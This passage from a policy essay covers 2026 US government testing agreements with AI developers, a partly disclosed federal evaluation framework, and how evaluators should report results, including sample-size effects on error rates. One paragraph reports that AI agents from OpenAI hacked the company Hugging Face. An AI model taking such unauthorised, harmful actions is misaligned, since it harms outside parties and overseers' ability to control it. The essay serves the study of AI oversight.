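The US government reached its agreement with Google DeepMind on 5 May 2026. CAISI can test Google's models before and after release. Developers may also supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testing those versions would remove one of the main causes of missed abilities, but the word "may" leaves the decision to Google. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI would test the models in classified environments and that the agreements built on earlier voluntary ones.

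The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An agreement doesn't guarantee that the government can use the access well. Someone who helped set up the federal AI safety effort in 2023 wrote in Tech Policy Press that its team had needed to work inside and alongside the AI companies but had "neither the funding nor the access", and that this gap remained.

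The government has a separate, mostly secret framework for evaluating frontier models. In August 2026 the Cato Institute (2026) criticised it because the government would not disclose which companies it covers, what criteria it uses, or which "trusted partners" get early access to models. The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the policy under freedom of information law and sued. The government released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it covers Google.

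### Why access is not yet evidence

By autumn 2026 the leading companies were promising outsiders more access. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that there were many doubts about the science of testing and the evaluators' independence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, published on 24 September 2026, discussed how to make the results of such access useful.

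That summer, three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises after AI agents from OpenAI hacked the company Hugging Face. They used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated. This was far more access than Ultra's testers had. But MINT Research notes that the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training, so the investigators could not address the question that matters most for preventing a repeat.

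The evaluator also has to report enough for readers to judge a result. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's ISED, recommends sharing enough for results to be "understood, trusted, and used responsibly". In a double-blind test, the number of prompts is one such detail. If a model gives harmful answers to 2% of 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points. With 50 prompts, it is about 2 points, as large as the rate.

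AVERI could publish that number, the rate of harmful answers for each type of hazard, the exact version of Flash-Lite and the state of its filters without revealing any questions. Google could agree to this before either side knows the score.
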